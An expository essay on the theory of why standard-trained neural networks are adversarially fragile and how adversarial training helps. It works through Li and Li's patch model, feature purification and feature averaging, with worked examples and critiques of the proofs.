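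starting weights + A · u + B · v + (amounts of other classes' directions) + (amounts of noise),

where u and v are now the directions of class i. The coefficients A and B measure how much of each the neuron has picked up.

The last two terms stay small for different reasons. Training only pushes the amounts of other classes' directions downwards. Once such an amount reaches zero, the neuron stops responding to patches with that direction, so the slope is zero and the amount stops falling. The noise term stays small because each noise vector occurs in only one training image, while u and v occur in every image of the class. The weights of a neuron for class i are therefore roughly A · u + B · v + noise.

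Li and Li first present this form as a heuristic, with the words "it seems". They prove it in full in the appendix for noiseless images and unlimited training data. For noisy images and a finite training set, they prove that the noise terms stay small, but their arguments are much shorter and mostly refer back to the noiseless case.

The main text also treats A and B as positive, although random starting weights make about half of them negative. A neuron with a negative A doesn't respond to robust patches, so its A doesn't grow. The proofs therefore follow only the largest A and the largest B among the neurons of a class.

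### When a network knows a class, and when it knows it robustly

Because u and v are perpendicular, a neuron's match with a robust patch is αA and its match with a non-robust patch is βB. In the simulation's setting, a single neuron therefore gives an image of its own class a score of

φ(2A) + 15 φ(B).

Either term alone can make the score high enough for the network to classify correctly. The score is 5.3 when A = 3 and B = 0, and 5 when A = 0 and B = 1. The other class scores about zero, so a score of 5 gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%. This is why Li and Li's criterion is that the network learns a class if and only if A or B is large enough.

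To fool the network, the attacker can swap one non-robust direction for another. In every non-robust patch, the attacker removes β · v and adds ε · v′, where v′ is the non-robust direction of a different class. Both changes stay within the budget, since they affect different coordinates. The table shows the result when each class has one neuron with the same A and B:

| A | B | Correct class, clean image | Correct class, after the swap | Wrong class, after the swap |
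|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 5.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 1 | 16.3 | 11.3 | 8.0 |

In the second row, the wrong class scores higher after the swap than the correct class did before it, because the budget is larger than β. In the third row, the network has learned both directions and A is three times as large as B, but the swap still changes the label. For large coefficients, A has to be about nine times as large as B to prevent this, because the combined strength of fifteen patches at 1.2 is nine times that of one patch at 2.

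So a network must rely mainly on A if it has robustly learned a class. Li and Li state this as a consequence of the weight form but do not prove it for mixed weights. Their two propositions, mentioned earlier, cover only networks whose weights point entirely along v or entirely along u, with one neuron per class and weights scaled up without limit. The first proposition, that the network built from v is fragile, follows from the swap. The second, that the network built from u is robust, has a problem that we discuss at the end.

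### The race between A and B

Projecting the weight update onto u and v gives a separate rule for each coefficient. In each step,

A grows by (η/k) × average of [ (1 − π) × Σ φ′(αA) α ], summed over the robust patches,

B grows by (η/k) × average of [ (1 − π) × Σ φ′(βB) β ], summed over the non-robust patches.

The factor 1/k appears because only one image in k belongs to the class. Early in training, all the matches are small and lie on the cubic part of φ, where the slope is z². In the simulation's setting, the sum for A is then (2A)² × 2 = 8A², and the sum for B is 15B². The density condition contains cubes because one factor of α or β comes from the patch itself and two come from the slope.

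The growth rates of 8A² and 15B² feed on themselves, since a coefficient that doubles grows four times as fast. A modest advantage therefore turns into a huge one. The simulation draws its starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 and has 100 neurons per class, so the largest starting value of each coefficient is typically about 0.025. If we treat the steps as continuous and hold π at one half, the two coefficients develop as follows:

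| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 40 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| 80 | 0.042 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.400 |
| 104 | 0.052 | 1.000 |

By the time B has grown fortyfold, A has only about doubled. π actually rises with the score, which slows the growth of A and B equally because both rules contain the factor 1 − π. A is therefore still about 0.052 when B reaches 1.

Once B passes 1, the slope for the non-robust patches stops rising, so B no longer accelerates. But the network is already confident by then, with a score of 5 and 1 − π below 1% at B = 1. For A to leave the cubic part of φ, it would have to reach 0.5, and by the rules above B would have to rise to about 33 in the meantime. The score would then be almost 490 and 1 − π around e⁻⁴⁹⁰, and getting there would take more than 10²⁰⁰ steps. In principle gradient descent would go on to learn the robust direction, but in practice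 learning the non-robust direction has already made the loss too small for that to happen.

### What Li and Li prove about standard training

The main theorem on standard training makes this argument general. Li and Li prove that if d is large enough, and training runs for a number of steps that is polynomial in d, the network will with high probability end up in the following state:

- It classifies every training image correctly.
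- It classifies almost every new image correctly.
- It still does so when someone replaces the robust direction in the new images with zeros.
- The swap from v to v′, with the other class chosen at random, fools it on almost every new image.

At this point the largest B is of order log d. Up to logarithmic factors, the largest A is at most of order 1/√d, which is about its initial size.

The proof has the same two stages as the example. For the first stage, Li and Li use an existing lemma about pairs of sequences in which each term grows at a rate set by a power of its current value. The lemma shows that the slower sequence stays near its starting value until the faster one has grown large. For the second stage, they show that each further increase of log d in the score takes about d times as many steps as the one before, so A cannot recover in a polynomial number of steps.

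The perturbation in the last point depends on the image and on the directions in the data, but not on the network. Someone who knew the directions could compute it before training began, and it would fool every network trained this way, whatever its starting weights. Li and Li suggest that this could help explain transfer. In their model, though, each class has only one non-robust direction, so separately trained networks all learn the same one. Real networks of different architectures often share few vulnerabilities, so photographs probably contain many fragile patterns, and different networks can learn different ones.

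### How much depends on the starting weights and the activation

A grows at a rate of 8A² and B at 15B², so A grows large first if its starting value is more than 15/8 times that of B. For example, if A starts at 0.05 and B at 0.025, A reaches 0.5 after about 90 steps, when B is still below 0.2, and the network learns the robust direction instead of the non-robust one.

With a single neuron whose A and B both start positive, A starts with the necessary lead about 31% of the time. With 100 neurons per class, only the largest starting values matter. These vary much less from one draw to the next, so the chance falls to about 0.4%. The result therefore needs a reasonably wide network, and in the theorem the width grows slowly with d.

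The result also depends on the activation function. If φ started with a fourth power instead of a cube, the growth rates would depend on the fourth powers of the strengths. One robust patch of strength 2 would then count for 16 and the non-robust patches for 15 in total, so the robust direction would grow slightly faster. The theorem excludes this case because it only allows exponents for which the non-robust patches have the larger total. With ordinary ReLU there would be no runaway growth. A neuron that responds to both kinds of patch would gain 2 units of A for every 15 units of B, so it would learn both directions in a fixed proportion, far from the ninefold dominance of A that the swap requires.

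The higher the exponent, the more the network favours strong patches over common ones. With an exponent of three, if the robust direction is ten times as strong and appears in one patch, the non-robust direction has to appear in more than 1,000, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has only 1,024 pixels. Li and Li argue that their assumptions resemble real images, but they do not measure the strengths and frequencies that determine which direction the network learns. Their experiments on photographs find that standard networks respond better to non-robust features than to robust ones, which fits the theory but does not test its mechanism.

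Real networks may also differ from Li and Li's model in when they are robust. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) compared a network's internal outputs for clean and corrupted images during standard training. In the shallow layers, the two became steadily less alike, which suggests that these layers are most robust early in training. Li and Li's model has no early robust phase. The two results do not directly conflict, because a layer's outputs can be stable without carrying information about the class.

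### Why the usual linear models miss the effect

Before this work, much of the theory of adversarial training dealt with linear classifiers on a Gaussian mixture, meaning data drawn from several normal distributions. Li and Li point out that standard training does not produce fragile classifiers on such data, so these models are a poor guide to why real networks are fragile.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) studies a typical case in which each input is yμ plus noise, where y is +1 or −1 and μ is a fixed vector. A classifier with weights θ is right when its margin, y θ · x, is positive. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can lower the margin by at most ε times the length of θ. If we fix that length at 1, the strongest attack lowers every training example's margin by ε, whatever direction θ points in. The direction that makes the smallest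 training margin as large as possible is therefore the same with and without the attack. Standard and adversarial training both converge to that direction, so adversarial training doesn't improve the classifier.

Against an L-infinity attacker, the margin instead shrinks by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For weight vectors of length 1, this sum ranges from 1 to √d, so the loss of margin depends on the weights' direction. Chen and colleagues' bound on the error under attack is correspondingly worse for norms above L2.

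Linear models can also show the effect. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong coordinate and many weak ones, standard training produces a linear classifier that is almost perfectly accurate but that small perturbations can almost always fool. The simple mixture lacks the effect because μ is the only direction that carries information about the label and the noise is equally strong in every direction, so there is no fragile alternative to learn. In Li and Li's non-linear network, the outcome also depends on the path of training. A lucky starting point can change it, whereas a linear classifier on separable data converges to the same direction from any starting point.

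More complicated mixtures weaken the contrast further. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) give each of two classes several clouds, with centres at right angles to one another. No classifier can withstand an L2 attack of about 0.71 on such data, but one that picks the nearest centre comes close to that limit. In an experiment with 20 clouds in 2,000 dimensions, standard training came close with a cubic-activation network, but not with a linear classifier or with ReLU or tanh networks. Min and Vidal also prove that standard training finds a nearly optimal robust classifier when the activation's exponent is above 2, if the clouds are tight enough and the starting weights small.

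The same kind of activation that goes with a fragile network in Li and Li's model goes with a robust one in Min and Vidal's, though Min and Vidal's version also divides by a power of the weight vector's length. In both models, each neuron's weights tend to align with one direction rather than a blend of several. Whether that makes the network robust depends on the directions available. Every cloud centre in Min and Vidal's data is a good direction to align with, while the direction that grows fastest in Li and Li's data is the one an attacker can erase.

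### Is there a robust network to find?

The claim that gradient descent misses a robust solution depends on the second proposition, which concerns a network whose neurons all point along u. The swap has no effect on this network, but the attacker can instead add ε · u′ to every patch, where u′ is the robust direction of another class.

With large weights, φ is almost linear, so we can add up the matches. The attacker lowers the correct class's score to the number of robust patches times (α − ε), in units of the weights' size. The wrong class's score rises to P × ε, because every patch now contains some of its direction. In the simulation's setting, the correct class scores 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 and the wrong class scores 16 × 1.2 = 19.2, so the attack succeeds. It would succeed at any budget above 0.118, about a tenth of the simulation's budget.

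The network that points along v does better against the same kind of attack. It starts with fifteen patches of evidence instead of one and fails only at budgets above 0.48. A budget of 0.3 therefore breaks the network built from "robust" directions but not the one built from "non-robust" directions. An attacker can't erase u from a patch that contains it, but can add a little u′ to every patch, which makes a classifier that sums u over all patches fragile. As a feature function, that sum is non-robust even though u is a robust direction.

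Li and Li's proof accounts for this attack. It bounds the wrong class's score by P, the number of patches, times the output for a single patch containing ε. But the next line drops P as a constant and compares the total strength of the robust patches with ε alone. This step is valid only if the robust patches outweigh P × ε.

That requirement conflicts with the density condition. Suppose there is one robust patch with α = 20, ε is 1, and β is just below 1. The network withstands the attack only if the image has fewer than 19 patches, but the non-robust direction grows faster during training only if there are about 8,000 or more non-robust patches. More generally, whenever the non-robust patches have the larger total of cubed strengths and ε is larger than β, P × ε is larger than the total strength of the robust patches. Smaller weights would put the matches on the cubic part of φ, but that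 doesn't help because the attacker then has the larger total of cubes.

The appendix's list of parameters treats P, α, β and ε as constants but also requires α to be far larger than ε, which makes the conflict hard to see. If α/ε can grow without limit while P stays fixed, the second proposition is true but the density condition fails.

The theorem on standard training still holds, because its proof doesn't use the second proposition. In this model, gradient descent learns v first, and the swap fools the trained network. But this does not establish that a robust network of the same form exists. At a budget above β, the attacker can remove v entirely, so A must dominate for the network to be robust, though that dominance does not guarantee robustness.

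If α is more than twice ε, a network could do better by having each neuron subtract a constant from its match with a patch. The constant could be large enough to cancel an added ε · u′ but not a robust patch that the attacker has weakened. Li and Li's neurons have no such constant. In the simulation, however, no classifier could do well against every attack. With α = 2 and a budget of 1.2, the attacker can move almost any two images from different classes to the point halfway between them, so the classifier must mislabel at least one.

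## How adversarial training makes the robust direction dominate

In standard training, the network learns the non-robust direction v first, which leaves the loss too small for it to learn much of the robust direction u. Li and Li argue that adversarial training prevents this, because the attack weakens v in the training images as soon as the network begins to rely on it. The loss stays high, so A, the amount of u in the weights, has time to grow. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Feature Purification* (2020) argues instead that adversarial training mainly cleans up features the network already has.

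### One step on the image, one step on the weights

Each round of training in Li and Li's model has two parts:

1. Change every training image by one gradient step that lowers the score of its correct class.
2. Change the weights by one step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, using the perturbed images with their original labels.

The perturbed image is

x̃ = x − clip( η̃ · ∇F(x) ),

where F is the score of the correct class, ∇F is its gradient with respect to the image, and η̃ is the attack's step size. The clip limits the change in each coordinate to the budget ε.

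The change is proportional to the gradient until it reaches ε, unlike in the fast gradient sign method, so the attack barely moves the input along a direction the network hardly uses.

We can work out how much of u and v the attack removes. Early in training, when all matches lie on the cubic part of φ, the gradient along u in a robust patch is α² × ΣA³, where the sum runs over the neurons of the correct class with a positive A. The same holds for v with β and B. After the attack, the strengths of the two directions are therefore

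α − min( ε, η̃ α² ΣA³ ) and β − min( ε, η̃ β² ΣB³ ).

Li and Li's simulation uses α = 2, β = 1, ε = 1.2 and η̃ = 1,000, so the attack reduces the strength of u to 2 − min(1.2, 4,000 ΣA³) and the strength of v to 1 − min(1.2, 1,000 ΣB³). If one neuron accounts for nearly all of each sum, the attack erases v once that neuron's B reaches 0.1. It can never erase u, because clipping limits the reduction to 1.2 and leaves u with a strength of at least 0.8.

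### The new growth rules

In standard training, each coefficient grew in proportion to its own square and to the total cubed strength of its patches. Adversarial training follows the same rule with the weakened strengths. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Li and Li's rules for the early part of training are

A grows by c × A² × Σ α³ (1 − min{ ε/α, a })³, summed over the robust patches,

B grows by c × B² × Σ β³ (1 − min{ ε/β, b })³, summed over the non-robust patches.

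The factors have the following meanings:

- c contains the learning rate and the probability that the network still gives to wrong classes. It is nearly constant while the scores are small.
- A², B², α³ and β³ appear for the same reasons as in standard training, with α and β still the strengths before the attack.
- a and b are the shares of u and v that the attack would remove without the clip. They are proportional to η̃ΣA³ and η̃ΣB³.
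- ε/α and ε/β are the largest shares that the clip allows.

In the simulation, ε/α is 0.6, so at least 40% of u remains. But ε/β is 1.2, so the attack can remove all of v and even reverse it. B then stays the same, rather than shrinking slightly as the formula would imply, because φ has a slope of zero when a neuron's match with a patch is negative.

### B stalls while A keeps growing

The table shows the result of these rules in the simulation's setting, with both coefficients starting at 0.025. Like the earlier table for standard training, it includes only the largest A and B and assumes the probability of the correct class stays at one half. Each step adds 0.025 × the growth factor × the square of the coefficient.

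| Step | A | Growth factor for A | B | Growth factor for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 7.3 | 0.025 | 14.3 |
| 100 | 0.042 | 5.0 | 0.073 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 0.061 | 1.4 | 0.090 | 0.3 |
| 300 | 0.068 | 0.51 | 0.093 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.097 | 0.01 |
| 1,380 | 1.25 | 0.51 | 0.098 | below 0.01 |

At first, B grows faster than A, much as it does in standard training. But the attack on v strengthens with the cube of B, and B levels off just below 0.1, whereas under standard training it had reached 1 by step 104.

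The growth factor for A also falls, from about 8 to (2 − 1.2)³, or 0.51, and then stays there. This makes robust learning about sixteen times slower than without the attack. If the loss stayed high and there were no attack, A would leave the cubic part of φ after about 190 steps, but with the attack it takes about 1,380. Most of that time passes while A is still small, because its growth depends on its square. Robust learning therefore seems to start late, although A grows from the beginning.

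A can grow for this long because B never makes the loss small, whereas in standard training it does. The perturbed images contain less and less of v, so the network stays close to 50% confident on them until A is large.

The table shows the mechanism but doesn't predict exact timings, because the rules leave out part of the attack. The gradient step also moves each image against the random part of the neurons' starting weights. In the simulation's setting, for a neuron with an A of 0.025, this movement removes about half of the neuron's match with a robust patch, while the movement along u removes only about 3%.

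### The theorem and a gap in its proof

Li and Li's theorem on adversarial training says that, if d is large enough and training runs for a number of steps that is polynomial in d, the network will with high probability end up in the following state:

- It classifies every training image correctly under every perturbation within the budget.
- It classifies almost every new image correctly when someone replaces the non-robust direction with zeros.
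- It classifies almost every new image correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

The largest A is then of order log d, the size B reaches in standard training. Li and Li set η̃ to d^c₀, for some c₀ between 0 and 1, and bound the largest B by about 1/d^c₀. Their condition for when B stops concerns the sum of its cubes, which gives only the weaker bound 1/d^(c₀/3). Both bounds go to zero as d grows. Many of the supporting lemmas have one-line proofs that refer back to standard training.

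The two claims about every perturbation have a more serious problem. To show that a wrong class's score stays low, Li and Li count only how strongly that class's neurons respond to the correct class's directions, and ignore what the attacker adds. But the attacker can add ε · u′ to every patch, where u′ is the robust direction of the wrong class. Under the theorem's assumptions, this fools a network built from the robust directions, as the previous section explained. The proof therefore supports the claim that A comes to dominate B, but not the claim that the resulting network is robust.

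The attack used in training never adds u′ either, because it only lowers the score of the correct class. If it did add u′ at the full budget, every image of the other class in the simulation's setting would contain 1.2 · u in all 16 patches. Training would then push A down with a factor of 16 × 1.2³, or about 28. The images of A's own class push it up with a factor of only 0.51, so A would shrink.

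Early in training, an attack with one gradient step would add almost no u′, because φ is nearly flat where a neuron barely matches a patch, but an attack with many steps could build it up. Li and Li state that their analysis extends to attacks that also raise the score of the strongest wrong class, but they do not work out that extension.

### The simulation

Li and Li tested the account on artificial images with two classes and 100 numbers per patch. They used 100 training images, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.1 for the weights and 1,000 rounds of training. In each round they recorded the largest A and the largest B for each class, and they measured robust accuracy with PGD.

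With standard training, B dominated throughout. With adversarial training, the network mainly learned v until around epoch 150, reaching perfect accuracy on clean test images but zero robust accuracy. The growth of B then slowed sharply, while A and the robust accuracy began to rise. This order of events matches the theory, and B levelled off at roughly the time expected from the simplified rules.

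The rise in robust accuracy is weaker evidence. An attacker with a budget of 1.2 can make images from different classes identical, so no classifier can have a true robust accuracy much above 50%. A classifier could also reach that level by giving every image the same label. Any higher measured accuracy would mean that PGD had missed successful attacks.

### When one attack step is not enough

Training real networks against one-step attacks often fails. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against either the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, or PGD, which takes several, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The network trained on one-step attacks had 85.6% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under PGD, while the network trained on PGD had 80.9% and 50.6%.

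In catastrophic overfitting, the network first becomes more robust and then loses all its robustness within a few training iterations. The loss around each image becomes so curved that the gradient at the clean image no longer points towards a damaging perturbation. The one-step attack used in training then does little harm, so the network can go back to relying on fragile patterns.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues could make robust accuracy collapse during training with one-step attacks by adding a faint pattern to each photograph, with a different pattern for each class. In one experiment, the pattern changed every pixel by 8/255, while the training attacks could change each pixel by at most 6/255. For about eight epochs, the network trained with one-step attacks used both the pattern and the original photograph. Then its robust accuracy collapsed and it used only the pattern. A network trained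 with PGD, a multi-step attack, continued to use both.

The collapse did not happen when the researchers first removed the photographs' components along the directions of the added patterns. Li and Li assume that all their directions are perpendicular, so their model may exclude the overlap that makes one-step training fail. The comparison is indirect because their attack does not use the sign of the gradient.

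Li and Li name multi-step attacks and deeper networks as future work. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, give guarantees for two-layer networks of any width and with any starting weights, trained with PGD, a multi-step attack. But they assume that a linear classifier can separate the classes, which removes much of the competition between directions that Li and Li try to explain.

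### Images that a network fits only by memorising

According to the theorem, robustness on the training images carries over to new images, but on CIFAR-10 it does so only partly. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) reproduces training curves for perturbations of size 8/255. Test accuracy is above 80% on clean images but only about 50% under attack, although robust accuracy on the training images can become very high.

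The same two researchers show how a network could end up like this. They start with an accurate but fragile classifier and change its output within distance ε of each training image to that image's label. The new classifier is perfectly robust on the training images but as fragile as before on new ones. For N training images of D coordinates each, this change needs only about N × D extra parameters, whereas a classifier that is robust on new images can need exponentially many in D. They also prove that adversarial training of a two-layer network leads to this kind of memorisation on a different kind of patch data.

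*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* links memorisation to particular images. It trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six kinds of robust training with ten random seeds each, and evaluated each network when its robust accuracy was highest. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images. For a much larger architecture, the number was 1,559. In the paper's theory, these images have robust features that the network cannot represent, and forcing the network to fit them makes it memorise noise instead. Li and Li's theorem doesn't cover such images, because every image in their model contains its class's robust direction and every neuron can align with it.

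### How the outcome depends on the budget

Li and Li place the budget between the strengths of the two directions. Their rules also predict what should happen elsewhere. For the worked example, the lowest values that the growth factors can reach are:

| Budget ε | Lowest factor for A | Lowest factor for B | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 7.7 | B dominates |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.9 | Nearly a tie |
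| 1.2 | 0.51 | 0 | A dominates |
| 1.9 | 0.001 | 0 | A dominates, but extremely slowly |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | Both stall |

When ε is below β, the attack weakens v but can't erase it, so B keeps growing. At a budget of 0.2, B still has the advantage over A. The network may still be robust at that budget, because a classifier built from v can withstand budgets up to about 0.48. At 0.5, A has the larger factor but B has a head start, and small differences in the starting weights determine which one dominates.

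When ε is above α, the attack can erase both directions, and A and B stall while they are still small. When ε is just below α, A eventually dominates, but it grows about 500 times more slowly at ε = 1.9 than at ε = 1.2. When ε is above α/2, which is 1 here, no classifier can be robust, even if A dominates.

Linear classifiers have a similar threshold. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives the best linear classifier for two normally distributed classes when an L-infinity attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε. Each weight is the matching coordinate of the class mean, shrunk towards zero by ε, or zero if that coordinate is smaller than ε in magnitude. With a mean of (2, 1) and ε = 1.2, the weights are (0.8, 0).

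Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues varied the strength of the pattern they added to photographs and trained networks with one-step attacks at several budgets. When the pattern was weaker than the budget, clean accuracy was about the same as on the original photographs, so the network seemed to ignore the pattern. When the pattern was stronger than the budget, clean accuracy reached 100%, which indicates that the network relied on it. This fits the predicted threshold, but the switch is not always complete, since the PGD-trained network described above used both the photographs and a pattern slightly stronger than its budget.

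Training also fails at large budgets in practice. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that setting all the weights of a linear model to zero minimises the adversarial loss when the budget is large enough. The classifier then gives every image the same scores. The proof does not cover deep networks, but when Liu and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10 with large budgets, the early gradients were small and the weights stayed near their starting values.

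Raising the perturbation budget gradually from zero during training reduced the error under Square Attack from 19.6% to 16.8% for handwritten digits at an L-infinity budget of 0.4. For one CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, it reduced the error on clean images from 28.3% to 23.6%, but the error under PGD stayed at about 56%.

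## The view that each neuron absorbs a vulnerable average of many features

Li and Li's explanation requires each class to have a non-robust direction v that an attacker can erase, but two other theories do not. In the artificial data these two theories use, no single direction is easy to erase, but gradient descent mixes many directions into each neuron's weights. An attacker can then change the input slightly along all of those directions, and the neuron adds up the changes, much as the linear cat-and-dog classifier added up tiny changes to 3,072 pixel values.

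According to Allen-Zhu and Li's *Feature Purification*, this mixture of features makes up a small part of each neuron's weight vector, whereas in Li and colleagues' theory of feature averaging, it makes up nearly the whole vector.

### Images made from a few features out of many

Allen-Zhu and Li build each input from d feature directions M₁, …, M_d, which all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another:

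x = z₁M₁ + z₂M₂ + … + z_dM_d + noise.

The number zⱼ is the amount of feature j in the input, and most of these amounts are zero. A typical input contains about s features, mostly in amounts near ±1/√s, so its length is about 1 before the noise. Researchers call this sparse coding and often use it to model images, text and speech. Real images have some of this structure. Allen-Zhu and Li rebuilt CIFAR-10 images from about 4% of the first-layer features of an adversarially trained network.

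The label y is the sign of the sum

w*₁z₁ + w*₂z₂ + … + w*_d z_d,

where the w* are fixed numbers of similar size. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each of them be +1 or −1. Each feature in the input then votes for one of the two classes.

The main theorems apply when s = d^0.36. If d is 10,000, s is about 27.5, and each feature that occurs has an amount of about ±0.19.

A linear classifier can compute the sum directly by using the direction w*₁M₁ + … + w*_dM_d, which we call the label direction. Without noise, this classifier is always right. But the label direction has length √d = 100, so a perturbation of length 0.01 against it changes the score by 1, about the size of a typical score.

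A classifier can avoid this problem by measuring how well the input matches each feature, discarding every match smaller than 1/(2√s), about 0.095, and adding up the rest. An attacker then gains nothing by adding a trace of all 10,000 features, because each trace falls below the threshold. Allen-Zhu and Li show that this classifier withstands perturbations much shorter than 1/√s, which is 0.19 here, and that no classifier can do much better. A ReLU neuron that subtracts a constant from its match applies this kind of threshold, so a two-layer network can represent the robust classifier.

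### How each neuron settles on one feature

In Allen-Zhu and Li's network, each neuron outputs

ReLU(w · x − b) − ReLU(−w · x − b),

which is zero unless the match w · x exceeds the threshold b in size. The network's score is the sum over all neurons. Training changes the weights w, while b rises on a fixed schedule.

The starting weights are small and random, so each neuron matches some features slightly better than others. As b rises, the neuron responds to fewer and fewer inputs, and these tend to contain the feature it already matches best. Its weight updates then add more of that feature. The proof covers neurons whose squared match with one feature starts above 2.02 σ² log d while the squared matches with all the others are below 2.01 σ² log d, where σ is the standard deviation of the starting weights. These limits differ by half a percent, so a tiny lead is enough.

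If the network has slightly more than d neurons, every feature gets at least one neuron of this kind. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the process to a lottery because the random starting weights determine the outcome. Accuracy stays at around 50% until the process ends.

### Why gradient descent keeps adding the other features

Once the neurons have specialised, the loss begins to fall. Up to constants and overall scale, a neuron for feature j ends up with the weights

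w ≈ Mⱼ + (s/d) × (the label direction without feature j).

The second term is the dense mixture. It contains nearly all d features, but only s/d of each, or 0.00275 in our example.

To see where it comes from, consider one step of gradient descent. The step changes the neuron's weights by approximately

η × average of [ q × y × (z₁M₁ + … + z_dM_d) ],

where q is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label and the average counts only inputs that activate the neuron. The noise has averaged out. How far does this step move the weights along the label direction? Multiplying the two gives

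η × average of [ q × y × (w*₁z₁ + … + w*_dz_d) ].

But y is the sign of the sum in brackets, so y times the sum is never negative, and so q is never negative either. Every input that activates the neuron therefore pushes its weights towards the label direction, and no input pushes them away from it.

A simplified calculation also explains the size of the mixture. Every input that activates the neuron contains feature j, but only a fraction of about s/d of them contain any other given feature. Two features of the same size are equally informative about the label when both are present, so each step adds about d/s times as much of feature j as of any other feature.

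Gradient descent doesn't remove the mixture later, because the mixture barely affects the network's output on ordinary inputs. An input of length 1 typically has a match of about 1 with the label direction, so its match with the mixture is only about 0.003, compared with 0.19 for a feature that is present. But the mixture has length s/√d, or 0.28, so a perturbation of length 1 along it produces a match of 0.28, about a hundred times that of a natural input of the same length.

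### What the mixture costs the whole network

The hundredfold difference applies only to the mixture. We can estimate the effect on the network by assuming that one neuron responds to each of the roughly 27.5 features in an input and ignoring the thresholds and the theory's unspecified constants. The output is then a sum of terms of ±0.19 and is typically about 1 in size.

A perturbation of length 0.13 along the mixture shifts each active neuron by 0.13 × 0.275, or 0.036. Together, the neurons shift the output by about 1, enough to cancel it. Without the mixtures, the same perturbation would shift the output by only 0.036. In that case, the attacker would do better to weaken the features that are present, but this would take a perturbation of length about 0.19.

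In this example, removing the mixtures modestly raises the perturbation length an attacker needs, from about 0.13 to 0.19. The gain is larger when more features occur at once. With s = 60, removing the mixtures raises the length from 0.03 to 0.13.

### What Allen-Zhu and Li prove

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that after standard training, the network classifies almost every new input correctly, but an attack against the label direction fools it on almost every input. The attack needs a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1/s^(0.5 + 10c), where c is a small positive constant. More data, longer training and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) do not help, so the fragility isn't a result of overfitting.

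Adversarial training then starts from this network. If it uses the one-step fast gradient method as the attack, the trained network withstands almost every perturbation of length up to 1/s^(0.5 + c), including ones this attack would not find. The total squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their total squared length. In our example, the mixture accounts for about 7% of a neuron's squared length, so removing it barely changes the weights' direction, which is why Allen-Zhu and Li call the process purification.

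In practice, adversarial training usually starts from random weights instead. Allen-Zhu and Li expect such a network to avoid learning the mixtures, but their theorem doesn't cover this case. The starting weights seem to have little effect on final robustness. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and seven steps of PGD, a ResNet-34 reached 45.7% robust accuracy from random weights and 46.0% from the weights of a standard network.

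The results extend to L-infinity attacks under an extra condition on the feature directions. Up to small constants in the exponents, a budget of 1/s² fools the standard network, while the adversarially trained one withstands 1/s^1.75. With s = 27.5, these budgets are 0.0013 and 0.0030.

#### Simpler models cannot be robust here

Allen-Zhu and Li also prove a lower bound for simpler models. It covers polynomials of any constant degree, including linear classifiers, and the neural tangent kernel, a simplified network whose neurons keep the on-off patterns of their random starting weights, so that training only fits a weighted combination of fixed features. Under perturbations with an L-infinity norm of up to 1/s¹⁰⁰, these models misclassify about half of the inputs or more, which is no better than guessing, however they are trained. This holds even when the data has no noise, where a linear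 classifier is perfectly accurate on unperturbed inputs.

A budget of 1/s¹⁰⁰ is less extreme than it looks, because the theorem lets s be a very small power of d. A linear classifier can withstand budgets well below 1/d, so the theorem can only hold if 1/s¹⁰⁰ is at least about 1/d, which means that s is at most about d^0.01. For d = 10,000, that limits s to about 1.1 features per input, so the bound is only meaningful for extremely large d. The reason behind it is more general. These models can't ignore weak matches, so an attacker can always add up many of them.

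#### Transfer, and a test on real perturbations

The theory also explains why perturbations transfer between networks. The label direction depends on the data, not on a network's starting weights, so every network trained this way contains a mixture along the same direction, and the same perturbation fools all of these networks.

If standard networks contain dense mixtures of features, their adversarial perturbations should also be dense, so rebuilding them should take many features. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this on CIFAR-10 with three architectures. They rebuilt perturbations from the features of an adversarially trained network, and perturbations for a standard network required more features than perturbations for the adversarially trained one. This fits the prediction, but the comparison favours it, because one would expect features from the adversarially trained network to describe that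 network's own weaknesses efficiently.

### When the whole weight vector is an average

In feature averaging, each neuron learns an average of many features, rather than a pure feature with a small mixture added. Li and colleagues use data that form K clusters, each a cloud of points around its own centre. The centres are vectors of length √d, all perpendicular to one another. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and neither class has many more clusters than the other. For example, a class "animal" might have clusters for cats, dogs and birds.

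The network has two layers and ordinary ReLU neurons. Half of the neurons add to the score for the positive class and half subtract from it. Li and colleagues prove that, with small starting weights and a small learning rate, every adding neuron ends up with nearly the same weights:

w ≈ λ × (the sum of all the positive class's centres) / d,

where λ grows slowly with training. The subtracting neurons learn the sum of the negative class's centres in the same way. The network is almost perfectly accurate on clean inputs, but an L2 perturbation with a length of order √(d/K) fools it almost every time. A network exists that withstands lengths of order √d, which is √K times as much.

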